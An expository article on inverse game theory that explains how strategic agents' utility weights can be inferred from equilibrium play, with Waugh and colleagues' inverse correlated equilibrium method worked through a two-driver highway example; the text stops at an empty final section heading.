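# Inferring the utility weights of strategic agents from equilibrium play

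## Games, utility features and the inverse problem

Inverse game theory studies how to infer what the players of a game want from how they play it. In ordinary game theory, an analyst specifies each player's utility, a number for how much the player likes each outcome, and works out what the players will do. Often, though, the analyst can observe the players' behaviour but not their utilities. For example, a city can count the cars on its roads without knowing how drivers weigh ten minutes against a litre of petrol. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan, 2026) gives traffic routing and electricity markets as typical cases. An analyst who recovers the utilities in these cases can forecast behaviour or design incentives for conditions that have not yet occurred.

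Economists studied versions of the problem long before it had a name. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) traces work on revealed preference, which tests whether a shopper's purchases are consistent with maximising some utility function, to Paul Samuelson in 1948. *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2018) recounts that by the 1990s econometricians were estimating car buyers' preferences and car makers' costs together, assuming that the makers' prices formed an equilibrium. Computer scientists came to the problem later, through work on teaching machines by example. *Inverse Game Theory* (Kuleshov and Schrijvers, 2016) poses it for any game whose utilities can be described by a small number of parameters.

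### Games and equilibria

A finite game in normal form consists of a set of players, a finite set of actions for each player i, and a utility function u_i that assigns a number to every outcome. An outcome a lists one action per player and can be written as a = (a_i, a_−i), where a_i is player i's action and a_−i is the actions of everyone else. A player may also choose at random, using a probability distribution over their own actions called a mixed strategy. A joint strategy σ is a probability distribution over outcomes, so it can describe players whose choices are correlated.

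A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. When nobody randomises, the condition is

u_i(a_i, a_−i) ≥ u_i(b_i, a_−i) for every player i and every alternative action b_i.

With mixed strategies the same inequality holds between expected utilities.

A correlated equilibrium drops the independence. Imagine a mediator who draws an outcome from σ and tells each player only that player's part of it; Waugh and colleagues use a traffic light as their example. The distribution σ is a correlated equilibrium if nobody wants to disobey, given what the recommendation reveals about the others:

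Σ σ(a_i, a_−i) [u_i(b_i, a_−i) − u_i(a_i, a_−i)] ≤ 0 for every player i and every pair of actions a_i, b_i,

where the sum runs over the possible actions a_−i of the others. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which σ is a product of independent strategies. The looser concept has practical advantages. As Kuleshov and Schrijvers point out, a linear program can find a correlated equilibrium, whereas computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable even with two players. No actual mediator is necessary either, because simple learning rules in repeated play lead to correlated equilibria.

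Both definitions rest on the idea of a deviation. A deviation for player i is a rule f that turns the action the player was about to take into the action it takes instead. The rule "whenever you would take the highway, take the back road" is a switch: it replaces one action by one other and leaves the rest alone. The regret of f at outcome a is what the player would gain by following the rule while everyone else stays put,

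r_f(a) = u_i(f(a)) − u_i(a),

and the expected regret under σ is the average of this over outcomes. A joint strategy is a correlated equilibrium when no deviation has positive expected regret, and an ε-equilibrium when none has expected regret above ε. A player with ten actions has ten billion such rules but only ninety switches. Fortunately the switches are enough for an exact equilibrium. Waugh and colleagues prove that if no switch gains more than ε, then no rule of any kind gains more than ε times the largest number of actions any player has.

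### Utility features and the two drivers

If the observer had to infer a separate number for every player at every outcome, the unknowns would soon outrun any data, since the number of outcomes grows exponentially with the number of players. Waugh and colleagues therefore replace the utilities with a vector-valued game. Each outcome a gives each player i a vector u_i(a) of utility features, quantities that an observer can measure, such as travel time, distance or the number of junctions on a route. The player's utility is the inner product of this vector with a vector of unknown weights:

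u_i(a | w) = ⟨u_i(a), w⟩ = w_1 × (feature 1) + w_2 × (feature 2) + …

All players share one weight vector w. Where tastes may differ, the observer can give each player a separate block of coordinates in a longer vector, or write separate weights w_i. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) uses separate weights for cars meeting at an intersection. Utility is linear in the weights, but the features can depend on the actions in any way, so they can represent congestion.

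The calculations below use a small example in which two drivers each choose between a highway and a back road. The highway takes 20 minutes and 3 litres of fuel if only one driver takes it, and 40 minutes and 4 litres each if both do. The back road always takes 30 minutes and 2 litres.

| Driver 1 takes | Driver 2 takes | Driver 1 spends | Driver 2 spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| highway | highway | 40 min, 4 l | 40 min, 4 l |
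| highway | back road | 20 min, 3 l | 30 min, 2 l |
| back road | highway | 30 min, 2 l | 20 min, 3 l |
| back road | back road | 30 min, 2 l | 30 min, 2 l |

Both drivers dislike spending time and fuel, so utility is −(w_t × minutes + w_f × litres), where the weights w_t and w_f are zero or positive. In the notation above, the feature vector is (−minutes, −litres). Subtracting the feature vector of a driver's chosen action from that of an alternative gives the regret features, whose weighted sum is the regret. A positive entry means the alternative would save time or fuel.

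| Switch | Other driver is on | Regret features (time, fuel) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| highway to back road | back road | (−10, +1) | −10w_t + w_f |
| highway to back road | highway | (+10, +2) | 10w_t + 2w_f |
| back road to highway | back road | (+10, −1) | 10w_t − w_f |
| back road to highway | highway | (−10, −2) | −10w_t − 2w_f |

A driver who gives up an empty highway, for instance, loses ten minutes and saves a litre.

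Suppose w_t = 1 and w_f = 4, so that a litre is as bad as four minutes. If Driver 1 has the highway and Driver 2 the back road, Driver 1's regret for switching is −10 + 4 = −6 and Driver 2's is −10 − 8 = −18. Neither gains by switching, so this split is a Nash equilibrium, as is the reverse assignment. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each driver takes the highway with probability q = 1/4, the solution to the indifference condition −6(1 − q) + 18q = 0. A traffic light that uses a fair coin to send one driver to the highway and the other to the back road produces a correlated equilibrium. The expected regret features are (−5, +0.5) for leaving the highway and (−5, −1) for joining it, so the expected regrets are −3 and −9.

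The inverse problem starts from the other end. The observer knows the features and has seen enough play to know σ, and looks for weights w such that

⟨r_f(σ), w⟩ ≤ 0 for every player's every deviation f,

where r_f(σ) is the vector of expected regret features. Every deviation contributes one linear inequality on w. Kuleshov and Schrijvers draw attention to a symmetry here: the equilibrium condition is linear in the joint strategy when the utilities are known, and linear in the utilities when the joint strategy is known. It follows that explaining a Nash equilibrium is easy even where finding one is hard.

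How much the observer learns from the inequalities depends on how the drivers play. Suppose Driver 1 is always on the highway and Driver 2 always on the back road. The only inequality that restricts the weights is then −10w_t + w_f ≤ 0, so the observer learns that a litre is worth at most ten minutes. If each driver instead takes the highway independently a quarter of the time, their two switches give w_f ≤ 4w_t and w_f ≥ 4w_t, so a litre is worth exactly four minutes. Barbara and colleagues show that the inequality becomes an equation when a player mixes between two actions in equilibrium, because the player must value them equally. If both drivers took the highway every day, the condition would be 10w_t + 2w_f ≤ 0, which no positive weights satisfy. Either the drivers would be making mistakes or the observer would have left out something they care about.

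### The single-agent ancestor

Machine learning researchers had faced the same problem with one agent. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) asked how to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process. In such a process, an agent moves between states that each carry a reward, and its current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The agent maximises the sum of its rewards over time, discounted at each step by a factor γ below 1.

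The condition for optimality resembles the equilibrium condition. Label the actions so that the agent takes action 1 in every state. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state Ng and Russell's result as

(P_1(s) − P_a(s)) (I − γP_1)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every state s and every other action a.

Here R lists the reward of each state, P_a(s) is the row of next-state probabilities after action a in state s, and P_1 stacks these rows for action 1. The product (I − γP_1)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state for an agent that keeps to its observed behaviour. So the inequality requires that departing from that behaviour for a single step never leads to states with a higher average value. The observer knows every term except R, and the inequality is linear in R.

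Ng and Russell noted that a large set of reward functions passes this test, a problem they called degeneracy. As a heuristic, they chose the reward function that separates the observed behaviour most sharply from its alternatives. Komanduru and Honorio show that the opposite problem can also arise, where no reward function fits the behaviour except zero everywhere. In borderline cases, the slightest error in the estimated probabilities can change whether a solution exists, and only an infinite sample would settle the question.

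Abbeel and Ng (2004) introduced the features in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They remarked that they could drive competently but could not confidently write down the reward function for "driving well", which trades off speed, following distance and lane changes. They therefore assumed that the reward of a state s is w·φ(s), where φ(s) is a vector of known features and w is a vector of unknown weights. The value of a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, is then w·μ(π), where μ(π), the policy's feature expectations, is the expected discounted total of each feature under π.

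Abbeel and Ng's algorithm alternates between finding the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin and computing the best policy for those weights. It stops when the margin falls below a tolerance ε. Some mixture of the policies it has found then has feature expectations within ε of the expert's, so for any weights of length at most 1, the mixture's value is within ε of the expert's. The mixture therefore does about as well as the expert under the expert's true reward, though Abbeel and Ng state explicitly that the algorithm need not recover that reward. The number of demonstrations needed for their guarantee grows with the number of features but does not depend on the number of states.

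### From optimality to regret

None of this carries over directly to several agents. In the two-driver game at w_t = 1 and w_f = 4, the best outcome for either driver is to have the highway alone. They cannot both have it, so at least one of them always falls short of an optimum. An observer who required each driver's outcome to be optimal would have to reject these weights, although both drivers may be playing sensibly.

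An observer who instead treats the road network as a fixed environment makes a subtler mistake. Suppose Driver 1 is on the highway, Driver 2 is on the back road, and the observer has measured the highway at 20 minutes and 3 litres. Driver 2 seems to have given up ten minutes to save a litre, which would mean w_f ≥ 10w_t. Driver 1 seems to have made the opposite choice, which would mean w_f ≤ 10w_t. If the drivers share the same weights, the observer must conclude that a litre is worth exactly ten minutes. But Driver 2 would have had to share the highway, at 40 minutes and 4 litres, which is worse than the back road on both counts, so the observer can't infer anything about the trade-off from Driver 2's choice.

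Regret corrects this, because it compares what a player got with what that player could have got by switching alone, given what the others were doing. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in the first version of *Computational Rationalization*, argued on these grounds that regret should take the place of single-agent optimality. Feature matching cannot do the same job, because identical features can hide different incentives to switch. A driver on the back road spends 30 minutes and 2 litres whether the highway is empty or busy, but would gain by switching if the highway were empty and a litre were worth less than ten minutes, and would gain nothing if it were busy.

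Inference is also harder because games often have several equilibria. According to *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a single observed equilibrium does not contain enough information to build an informative set of feasible rewards. For example, the two drivers may have different weights. If Driver 1 always takes the highway, the observed play bounds Driver 1's exchange rate but places no bound on Driver 2's until they trade places.

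### What no observer of play can recover

Some ambiguity would remain with any amount of data. The simplest case is w = 0. All-zero weights give every outcome the same utility, so players have no regret and every inequality holds whatever they do. These weights are useless for prediction because they make every pattern of play an equilibrium.

Equilibrium play also leaves the scale of the weights undetermined. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies every regret by that number and changes no signs, so drivers with weights (1, 4) and (10, 40) behave identically in equilibrium. Only the ratio of the weights can be inferred from play, which here is the number of minutes a driver would give up to save a litre. If each driver has separate weights, the scale is undetermined for each driver separately, and the observer cannot tell which of them minds delay more.

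Researchers normalise the parameters to exclude the all-zero solution and fix the scale. Kuleshov and Schrijvers require the parameters to sum to 1, and Feik and colleagues suggest also requiring that none be negative. The weights (1, 4) then become (0.2, 0.8). Normalising supplies no information about preferences. Kuleshov and Schrijvers note that in some games, parameters that give every outcome the same value still pass both the equilibrium test and the normalisation, which leaves the player as indifferent as one with zero weights.

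The least obvious ambiguity concerns amounts that a player's own action cannot affect. Adding a term g_i(a_−i) that depends only on the other players' actions to player i's utility leaves all regrets unchanged, because the term appears on both sides of every comparison that player i makes and cancels. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, call two games that differ only in this way strategically equivalent, and the added part the nonstrategic component. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) states, in more technical terms, that two games have the same gains from deviating exactly when their difference is nonstrategic.

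The nonstrategic component can matter a great deal to the players. Suppose both drivers live beside the highway, and each loses 20 units to noise whenever the other drives on it. At weights (1, 4) and without the noise, splitting up costs the pair 32 + 38 = 70 units, against 76 if both take the back road. With the noise, splitting up costs 90, so the pair would do better if both took the back road. Yet neither driver can reduce the noise they suffer by changing route, so every regret and every equilibrium stays the same. An observer who lists noise as a third feature will find a zero in that position of every regret vector, and any weight on it will fit. Candogan and colleagues prove more generally that altering only the nonstrategic component can make a game's Nash equilibria coincide with its Pareto optimal outcomes, those in which nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse.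 An observer therefore cannot tell from equilibrium play alone whether it serves the players well.

In a game with two players and two actions each, a player's utility function consists of four numbers. Strategic equivalence leaves one number undetermined for each of the opponent's actions, and scale leaves another undetermined, so only one remains to be inferred. In the formulas Aguirre Salazar and colleagues use for the correlated equilibria of such games, each player's utilities enter only through a single ratio and the signs of the differences, provided that neither action dominates the other. For a driver, the ratio is (10w_t + 2w_f) / (10w_t − w_f), the gain from leaving a shared highway divided by the gain from taking an empty one. A ratio of 3 corresponds to four minutes per litre. Without the features, the observer would have the number 3 but no way to express it in minutes and litres.

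*Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) proves that, among transformations that act on each player and each strategy separately, only the positive affine ones, which rescale and shift utilities, preserve the Nash equilibria of every game. So no other ambiguity of this kind applies to every game. A particular set of data can still fit many different weights. For example, if two drivers always take different routes, any weight from zero to ten minutes per litre fits their behaviour.

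### The main answers

Researchers differ on how to handle the weights that remain. Waugh and colleagues predict play without choosing among them, using the most random joint strategy whose regret is no greater than that of the observed play under every possible set of weights. Kuleshov and Schrijvers characterise the feasible set, which contains all the utilities under which the observed play is an equilibrium, and Barbara and colleagues work out how much data an observer needs to estimate it. Others assume a quantal response equilibrium, in which players make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lose them more utility. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) and *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) apply this approach to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Feik and colleagues pick the weights under which the players, taken together, had least to gain by deviating.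 Still others drop the equilibrium assumption and assume only that the agents are no-regret learners, whose average regret shrinks as they repeat the game, or let the observer intervene with payments and watch how the agents respond.

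## Predicting play without settling on one set of weights

An observer who wants a forecast could pick one of the weight vectors that fit, solve the resulting game and predict its equilibrium. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, give a small example in which this fails. Two players each choose between two actions. They get 1 each if both choose the first action, 2 each if both choose the second, and nothing if their choices differ. The observer sees them choose the first action every time. A game in which either match pays each player 1 explains this just as well, and in one of its equilibria both players toss a fair coin to choose. An observer who predicted coin-tossing would be wrong, because it is not an equilibrium of the real game, where the second action earns 1 on average against a coin-tossing opponent and the first earns only a half.

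Waugh and colleagues avoid the choice altogether and look for predictions that are safe whatever the true weights turn out to be.

### No more regret under any weights

Write R(σ, w) for the largest expected regret that any player has under the joint strategy σ when the weights are w:

R(σ, w) = max over f of ⟨r_f(σ), w⟩.

The maximum is over every player's deviations, including the one that changes nothing, which always has zero regret. R is therefore never negative, and it equals zero exactly when σ is a correlated equilibrium.

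Let σ be the players' real behaviour, σ̂ the observer's prediction and w* the true weights. Waugh and colleagues assume that the players would accept σ̂ in place of σ if it left them with no more regret, that is, if R(σ̂, w*) ≤ R(σ, w*). The observer cannot check this without knowing w*, and so checks every candidate instead:

R(σ̂, w) ≤ R(σ, w) for every w.

Waugh and colleagues call this condition strong rationality. It is sufficient because w* is one of the weight vectors it covers. An observer with no other information about the weights also needs it to guarantee a prediction that the players wouldn't reject. If a prediction breaks the condition at some w, nothing the observer has seen rules out players with those weights, and such players would prefer their real behaviour to the predicted one. An observer who thinks some weights very unlikely might reasonably risk breaking the condition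 there.

If the real behaviour is an equilibrium under the true weights, a strongly rational prediction is one too. If the players make mistakes that give them regret of up to ε, the prediction's regret is also at most ε. The observer doesn't need to find weights that make the observed play an exact equilibrium, or even assume that such weights exist. Tang and colleagues call the difference R(σ̂, w) − R(σ, w) the regret gap and credit Waugh and colleagues with the idea.

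### From infinitely many conditions to a polytope

Strong rationality is hard to compute with directly. It contains one inequality for every possible w, and if the observer treats w as an unknown alongside σ̂, the two are multiplied together in ⟨r_f(σ̂), w⟩. Products of unknowns make an optimisation problem non-convex, so a search can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The set of acceptable predictions is still convex, because it is the intersection of the convex sets of predictions allowed by each fixed w. The observer needs a finite description of this set.

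Linear-programming duality provides one. Take a single deviation f and ask whether its predicted regret can ever exceed all the observed regrets. This amounts to choosing w and a number t so as to

maximise ⟨r_f(σ̂), w⟩ − t, subject to t ≥ ⟨r_g(σ), w⟩ for every deviation g.

The maximum is never below zero, because w = 0 and t = 0 are allowed. If some w gives a positive value, doubling w and t doubles that value, so the maximum is infinite. The maximum is therefore either zero, in which case f passes the test, or infinite, in which case f fails. The dual of this program does not contain w. Solving it means finding non-negative numbers η_g that sum to 1 and satisfy r_f(σ̂) = Σ η_g r_g(σ), and such numbers exist exactly when the original maximum is zero.

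A prediction is thus strongly rational if and only if, for every deviation f, there are mixing proportions η^f such that

r_f(σ̂) = Σ_g η^f_g r_g(σ).

Each predicted regret vector must be a mixture of observed ones. Waugh and colleagues call the set of predictions that meet this condition the inverse correlated equilibrium (ICE) polytope. The condition ensures that no weight vector makes a predicted regret larger than every observed one. If a predicted regret vector lay outside the region spanned by the observed ones, a straight line (or, with more features, a hyperplane) would separate it from them, and the direction perpendicular to the line would give such a weight vector. The conditions are linear in both σ̂ and η, and the polytope is never empty because it contains the observed play.

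Aguirre Salazar and colleagues compare their estimators with a different method that they also call ICE, and find that it does poorly. That method, from a 2013 paper by Bestick and colleagues, searches for one set of utilities that makes the observed frequencies an approximate correlated equilibrium, so the comparison has no bearing on the polytope.

### The two drivers under unrestricted weights

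Suppose the two drivers split their days evenly between the two outcomes in which they take different roads. Each driver's expected regret features, calculated earlier, are (−5, +0.5) for leaving the highway and (−5, −1) for joining it, while doing nothing contributes (0, 0). Every predicted regret vector must lie inside the triangle formed by these three points.

Write p_HB for the predicted probability that Driver 1 takes the highway and Driver 2 the back road, and p_BH, p_HH and p_BB for the other outcomes. Driver 1's predicted regret features are then

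(10p_HH − 10p_HB, 2p_HH + p_HB) for leaving the highway, and
(10p_BB − 10p_BH, −p_BB − 2p_BH) for joining it.

The triangle's upper edge runs from (0, 0) to (−5, +0.5), so all points inside it satisfy time + 10 × fuel ≤ 0. For leaving the highway, the left-hand side is 30p_HH, so p_HH must be zero. The lower edge runs from (0, 0) to (−5, −1) and requires time − 5 × fuel ≤ 0. For joining the highway, the left-hand side is 15p_BB, so p_BB must also be zero. The remaining edge requires the time entry to be at least −5, which caps p_HB and p_BH at one half each. Since they must add up to 1, both equal one half, and the polytope contains only the observed play.

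Each edge corresponds to a kind of driver the observer has to allow for. The upper edge corresponds to a driver who values a litre of fuel at ten minutes. This driver is indifferent between staying on an empty highway and leaving it, but would certainly leave a crowded one. The lower edge corresponds to weights of (1, −5), which describe a driver who enjoys burning fuel and would spend five minutes to burn another litre. The third edge corresponds to weights of (−1, 0), which describe a driver who enjoys delay. An observer who refuses to rule out any weights has to guard against the last two drivers as well, even though nobody expects to meet people who like wasting fuel or time.

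With enough features, the same thing happens in every game. Tang and colleagues prove that if a prediction matches the observed play's regret under every possible reward function, and the players may use every possible deviation, the prediction must be identical to the observed play. Their proof uses a reward function that gives every player −1 for a single outcome and 0 for all others. A player's regret is then the probability of that outcome, since any other action would have avoided it. Strong rationality therefore requires that no outcome be more likely in the prediction than in the data. Since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, they must be equal. An observer can predict something other than the observed play only if the features, or something else the observer knows, rule out some utilities.

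### Restricting the weights to a set K

In the extended version of *Computational Rationalization*, the observer can limit the weights to a set K and require R(σ̂, w) ≤ R(σ, w) only for w in K. Since the scale of the weights makes no difference, the observer can treat K as a convex cone. The mixture condition becomes

Σ_g η^f_g r_g(σ) − r_f(σ̂) ∈ K* for every deviation f,

where the dual cone K* consists of the vectors whose inner product with every member of K is zero or positive. In other words, the predicted regret vector may now differ from a mixture of observed ones, so long as nobody with weights in K would count the difference as extra regret.

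If K contains all weights, K* contains only the zero vector, and the condition is the earlier equality. If K consists of the non-negative weights, K* consists of the non-negative vectors, so each predicted regret vector must be no greater than some mixture of observed ones in every feature. If the observer knows the weights exactly, K is a single ray, and the condition limits only one number per deviation, the regret at those weights.

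Non-negative weights are a natural assumption for the two drivers, and they remove the constraints that came from fuel-lovers and delay-lovers. Both drivers still can't be on the highway together, because a driver could plausibly value a litre of fuel at ten minutes. But they may now both be on the back road, provided that p_BB is no larger than p_BH or p_HB. This limit comes from a driver who cares only about time. When the mediator recommends the back road, this driver would save ten minutes by joining an empty highway and lose ten by joining an occupied one. The driver will therefore obey only if the highway is at least as likely to be occupied as empty. A driver who also cares about fuel has even less reason to join the highway.

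The polytope therefore contains every prediction in which p_HH = 0, p_BB is no larger than either of the other two probabilities, and neither of those is above one half. This depends on counting doing nothing as a deviation. Under the observed play, each driver would lose an average of five minutes by leaving the highway. Without the do-nothing deviation, the observer would have to predict a loss of at least five minutes too, and only the even split achieves that for both drivers. With it, a prediction has to be as stable as the observed play only where someone could gain by deviating from the observed play. Elsewhere, it's enough that nobody gains by deviating from the prediction.

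### Choosing the most random prediction

Waugh and colleagues choose the prediction in the polytope with the greatest Shannon entropy, H(σ̂) = −Σ_a σ̂(a) log σ̂(a), which is highest when probability is spread evenly. For the two drivers with non-negative weights, only three outcomes are possible: the two with one driver on each road, and the one with both drivers on the back road. The polytope includes the even distribution over these outcomes, so the observer predicts each with probability one third.

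The reason for maximising entropy is that it gives the smallest worst-case log loss when the real behaviour can be any strongly rational distribution. Log loss, −Σ_a σ(a) log σ̂(a), is the average penalty for a forecaster who gives outcome a the probability σ̂(a) when its real probability is σ(a). It grows without limit as the forecaster's probability for an outcome that can happen approaches zero. Waugh and colleagues take the worst-case result from *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004), which shows that it holds very generally for closed convex sets of distributions.

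The argument is short. Let p be the maximum-entropy member of a convex set, and imagine moving from p a little way towards another member q. Entropy can't rise, and calculating its rate of change shows that this requires

−Σ_a q(a) log p(a) ≤ H(p).

So a forecaster who announces p has an expected loss of at most H(p), whichever member of the set is the truth. Any other forecast has an expected loss above H(p) if the truth is p, because expected log loss is lowest when the forecast equals the truth. Here the maximum-entropy forecast loses log 3, or about 1.10, whatever the drivers do within the polytope. Forecasting an even split between the two observed outcomes loses only 0.69 if that is right, but the loss is infinite if the drivers ever both take the back road.

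The prediction is still odd, because the observer may have watched for years without once seeing both drivers on the back road, yet predicts it for one day in three. The guarantee protects against an adversary who can choose any behaviour in the polytope, and the observer uses the data only to learn which regrets the players tolerate. Counting outcomes is better for forecasting the same game with plenty of data, and in Waugh and colleagues' routing experiment it overtook their method after about 10,000 observations. Grünwald and Dawid avoid recommending maximum entropy, noting that all minimax approaches have problems and that maximising entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating.

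*Maximum Entropy Correlated Equilibria* (Ortiz, Schapire and Kakade, 2007) had already used maximum entropy to select equilibria in games with known utilities. It derived properties of the most random correlated equilibrium and gave two gradient-based algorithms that converge to it. In the polytope's terms, this is the case where K is a single ray and the observed play has no regret. Setting the weights to (1, 4), so that a litre is worth four minutes, gives the last row of this table.

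| Weights the observer allows | Both on highway | Driver 1 on highway, Driver 2 on back road | Driver 1 on back road, Driver 2 on highway | Both on back road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, including negative | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Non-negative | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Exactly (1, 4) | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

The observer who knows the most about the drivers makes the vaguest prediction, because each additional weight vector in K adds a condition that a safe prediction must meet. An observer who knows less has fewer safe predictions to choose from and must stay closer to the data. At four minutes per litre, the drivers will put up with meeting on the highway one day in ten, but an observer who thinks that a litre might be worth ten minutes can't allow any such meetings in the prediction.

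### The dual problem and the form of the prediction

Maximising entropy over the polytope is a convex problem, but a large one. Consider seven drivers with four routes each. There are 4⁷ = 16,384 outcomes and 7 × 4 × 3 = 84 switches, so the observer has to find 16,384 probabilities and 84² = 7,056 mixing proportions. Waugh and colleagues prefer to solve the dual problem, which has one vector of multipliers λ^f for each deviation, with as many entries as there are features:

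minimise Σ_f max_g ⟨r_g(σ), λ^f⟩ + log Z(λ), where Z(λ) = Σ_a exp(−Σ_f ⟨r_f(a), λ^f⟩).

With four features, the dual has 84 × 4 = 336 unknowns. If the observer restricts the weights to K, each λ^f must also lie in K.

The multipliers play the role of utility weights. The inner product ⟨r_f(a), λ^f⟩ is the regret of deviation f at outcome a for a player with weights λ^f, and the first term of the dual adds up the largest regrets in the observed play under each of these weight vectors. Once the observer has the best multipliers, the prediction is

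σ̂(a) = exp(−Σ_f ⟨r_f(a), λ^f⟩) / Z(λ).

An outcome thus becomes exponentially less likely as its total regret rises. The last row of the table above follows from this, with multipliers of about 0.026 × (1, 4) for each driver's switch from the highway to the back road and zero for the opposite switch. When both drivers are on the highway, each has a regret of 18, so the factor is exp(−0.026 × 36) ≈ 0.39. When only one is on the highway, that driver's regret is −6, so the factor is exp(0.026 × 6) ≈ 1.17. When both are on the back road, neither can leave the highway, so the factor is 1. Dividing each outcome's factor by the total of 3.73 gives probabilities of 0.10 for both drivers on the highway, 0.31 for each of the two outcomes with one driver there, and 0.27 for both on the back road.

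In practice, the observer has only a sample of play, so Waugh and colleagues let the prediction miss each constraint by up to ν, the slack, with a penalty of C per unit of slack. For any weights w, the prediction's regret then exceeds that of the sampled play by at most ν‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. In the dual, C limits the combined size of the multipliers. Waugh and colleagues recommend setting C to at least ‖w*‖₁ where possible, because a smaller value would exclude the true weights w*.

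Their algorithm solves the dual by exponentiated gradient descent, which multiplies the unknowns by correction factors instead of adding corrections to them, as ordinary gradient descent does. It writes each λ^f as the difference of two positive vectors, α^f − β^f, starts all their entries at the same small value, and repeats the following steps.

1. Give each outcome a the score exp(−Σ_f ⟨r_f(a), λ^f⟩), and divide by the sum of the scores to get the current prediction.
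2. For each deviation f, find the deviation g with the largest regret in the observed play under the weights λ^f.
3. Subtract the predicted regret features of f from the observed regret features of g. The result is the gradient for λ^f.
4. Multiply each entry of α^f by exp(−step × gradient) and each entry of β^f by exp(+step × gradient), using a step size that shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds so far.
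5. Rescale all the entries to keep their total within C.

If, for example, the current prediction gives drivers more regret over lost minutes than the data can account for, the gradient for time is negative. Step 4 then increases the weight on time in λ^f, which makes outcomes in which drivers could have saved time less likely in the next round. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of deviations times the number of features. The observer can measure how far the current solution is from the best one and stop when the gap is small enough. Step 1 takes the most computation because it visits every outcome, although Waugh and colleagues point out that this can be avoided in games with a compact structure, such as those in which each player's utility depends on only a few other players.

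### How much play the observer needs to see

The data enter all these calculations only through the expected regret features. This matters a great deal for the amount of data required, because the observer can estimate a few hundred averages from a sample that is much too small to reveal the probabilities of 16,384 outcomes. Let |Φ| be the number of deviations, d the number of features and Δ the widest range that any one regret feature covers. The extended version of the paper shows that if the observer has seen

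T ≥ log(2|Φ|d / δ) / (2ε²)

independent outcomes, then with probability at least 1 − δ the regret of the sampled play exceeds that of the real behaviour by no more than εΔ‖w‖₁, for all w at once.

The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that the average of T bounded observations lies more than εΔ from its true value by 2exp(−2ε²T). There are |Φ|d such averages, so the chance that any of them is that far off is at most |Φ|d times this bound. Setting that product equal to δ and solving for T gives the number of observations needed. With 84 switches, 4 features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the observer needs log(13,440) / 0.02, or about 476 observations, under 3 per cent of the number of possible outcomes. The 2011 version's bound was four times as large, about 1,900 observations, because Waugh and colleagues defined Δ there as the largest magnitude of a regret feature, which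 can be half the width of its range.

The number of outcomes doesn't appear in the formula, so adding players requires little extra data. Halving ε, however, takes four times as much data. For the two drivers, with 4 switches and 2 features, the same ε and δ require 289 days. The time saved by a switch ranges from −10 to 10 minutes, so Δ is 20, and at weights (1, 4) the guarantee allows an error of 0.1 × 20 × 5 = 10 units of utility, more than half the largest gain a driver can get from any switch. The guarantee also depends on the units of the features. If the observer measures fuel in tenths of a litre, the same preferences become (1, 0.4), Δ is still 20, and the allowed error falls to 2.8 units. An observer who wants a useful guarantee should therefore scale the features to have similar ranges.

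### Which equilibrium the players chose

Strong rationality depends only on regrets, so it can't distinguish between equilibria that are equally stable. Suppose Driver 1 takes the highway every day and Driver 2 always takes the back road. The observed regret vectors are (−10, +1) for Driver 1, (−10, −2) for Driver 2, and zero for the switches that never apply. If the drivers swapped roads permanently, the same vectors would appear with the names exchanged. Because both drivers share one set of weights, the polytope treats the two arrangements alike, and the maximum-entropy prediction with unrestricted weights gives each a probability of one half. The observer therefore predicts that Driver 2 will take the highway on half of all days, despite never having seen this happen. Giving each driver separate weights prevents this, because the observer must then allow for the possibility that Driver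 2 hates using fuel and would always regret taking the highway.

Waugh and colleagues' remedy is to match utilities as well. Utility matching requires each player's expected features to be the same in the prediction as in the data,

Σ_a σ̂(a) u_i(a) = Σ_a σ(a) u_i(a) for every player i,

so that every player is exactly as well off under the prediction, whatever the weights. The condition is linear, so the problem remains convex. Driver 1 averages 20 minutes in the data, and the only way to average 20 minutes is to have the highway alone every day, so the prediction becomes correct. Utility matching also repairs the earlier prediction of one third for each outcome. At weights (1, 4), that prediction costs each driver 36 units on average, where the real behaviour costs 35, so it gives the drivers no more regret but leaves them worse off. Tang and colleagues make the same point with their coordination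 game, in which always choosing the first action and always choosing the second both have zero regret, though the second pays twice as much.

Regret matching is a stricter condition, unrelated to the learning rule of the same name. It requires r_f(σ̂) = r_f(σ) for each deviation separately, with no mixing. Any prediction that satisfies it is strongly rational, and the condition would also keep Driver 1 on the highway. The drawback of both kinds of matching is that they tie the prediction to the game the observer has watched. If the city builds a new road, journey times ought to change, and some switches in the new game will have no counterpart in the old one. Strong rationality still makes sense in the new game, because the observer can compare the largest regret in each game.

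The method is also of little use when people play badly. If both drivers take the highway every day, no non-negative weights can explain it, but the polytope still exists. Both drivers regret 10 minutes and 2 litres a day, and no joint strategy in this game has larger regret features. Every prediction is therefore strongly rational with non-negative weights, and maximum entropy gives each of the four outcomes a probability of one quarter. The observer doesn't have to declare the drivers irrational, but the prediction doesn't reflect the fact that both took the highway every day.

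### Games with several steps

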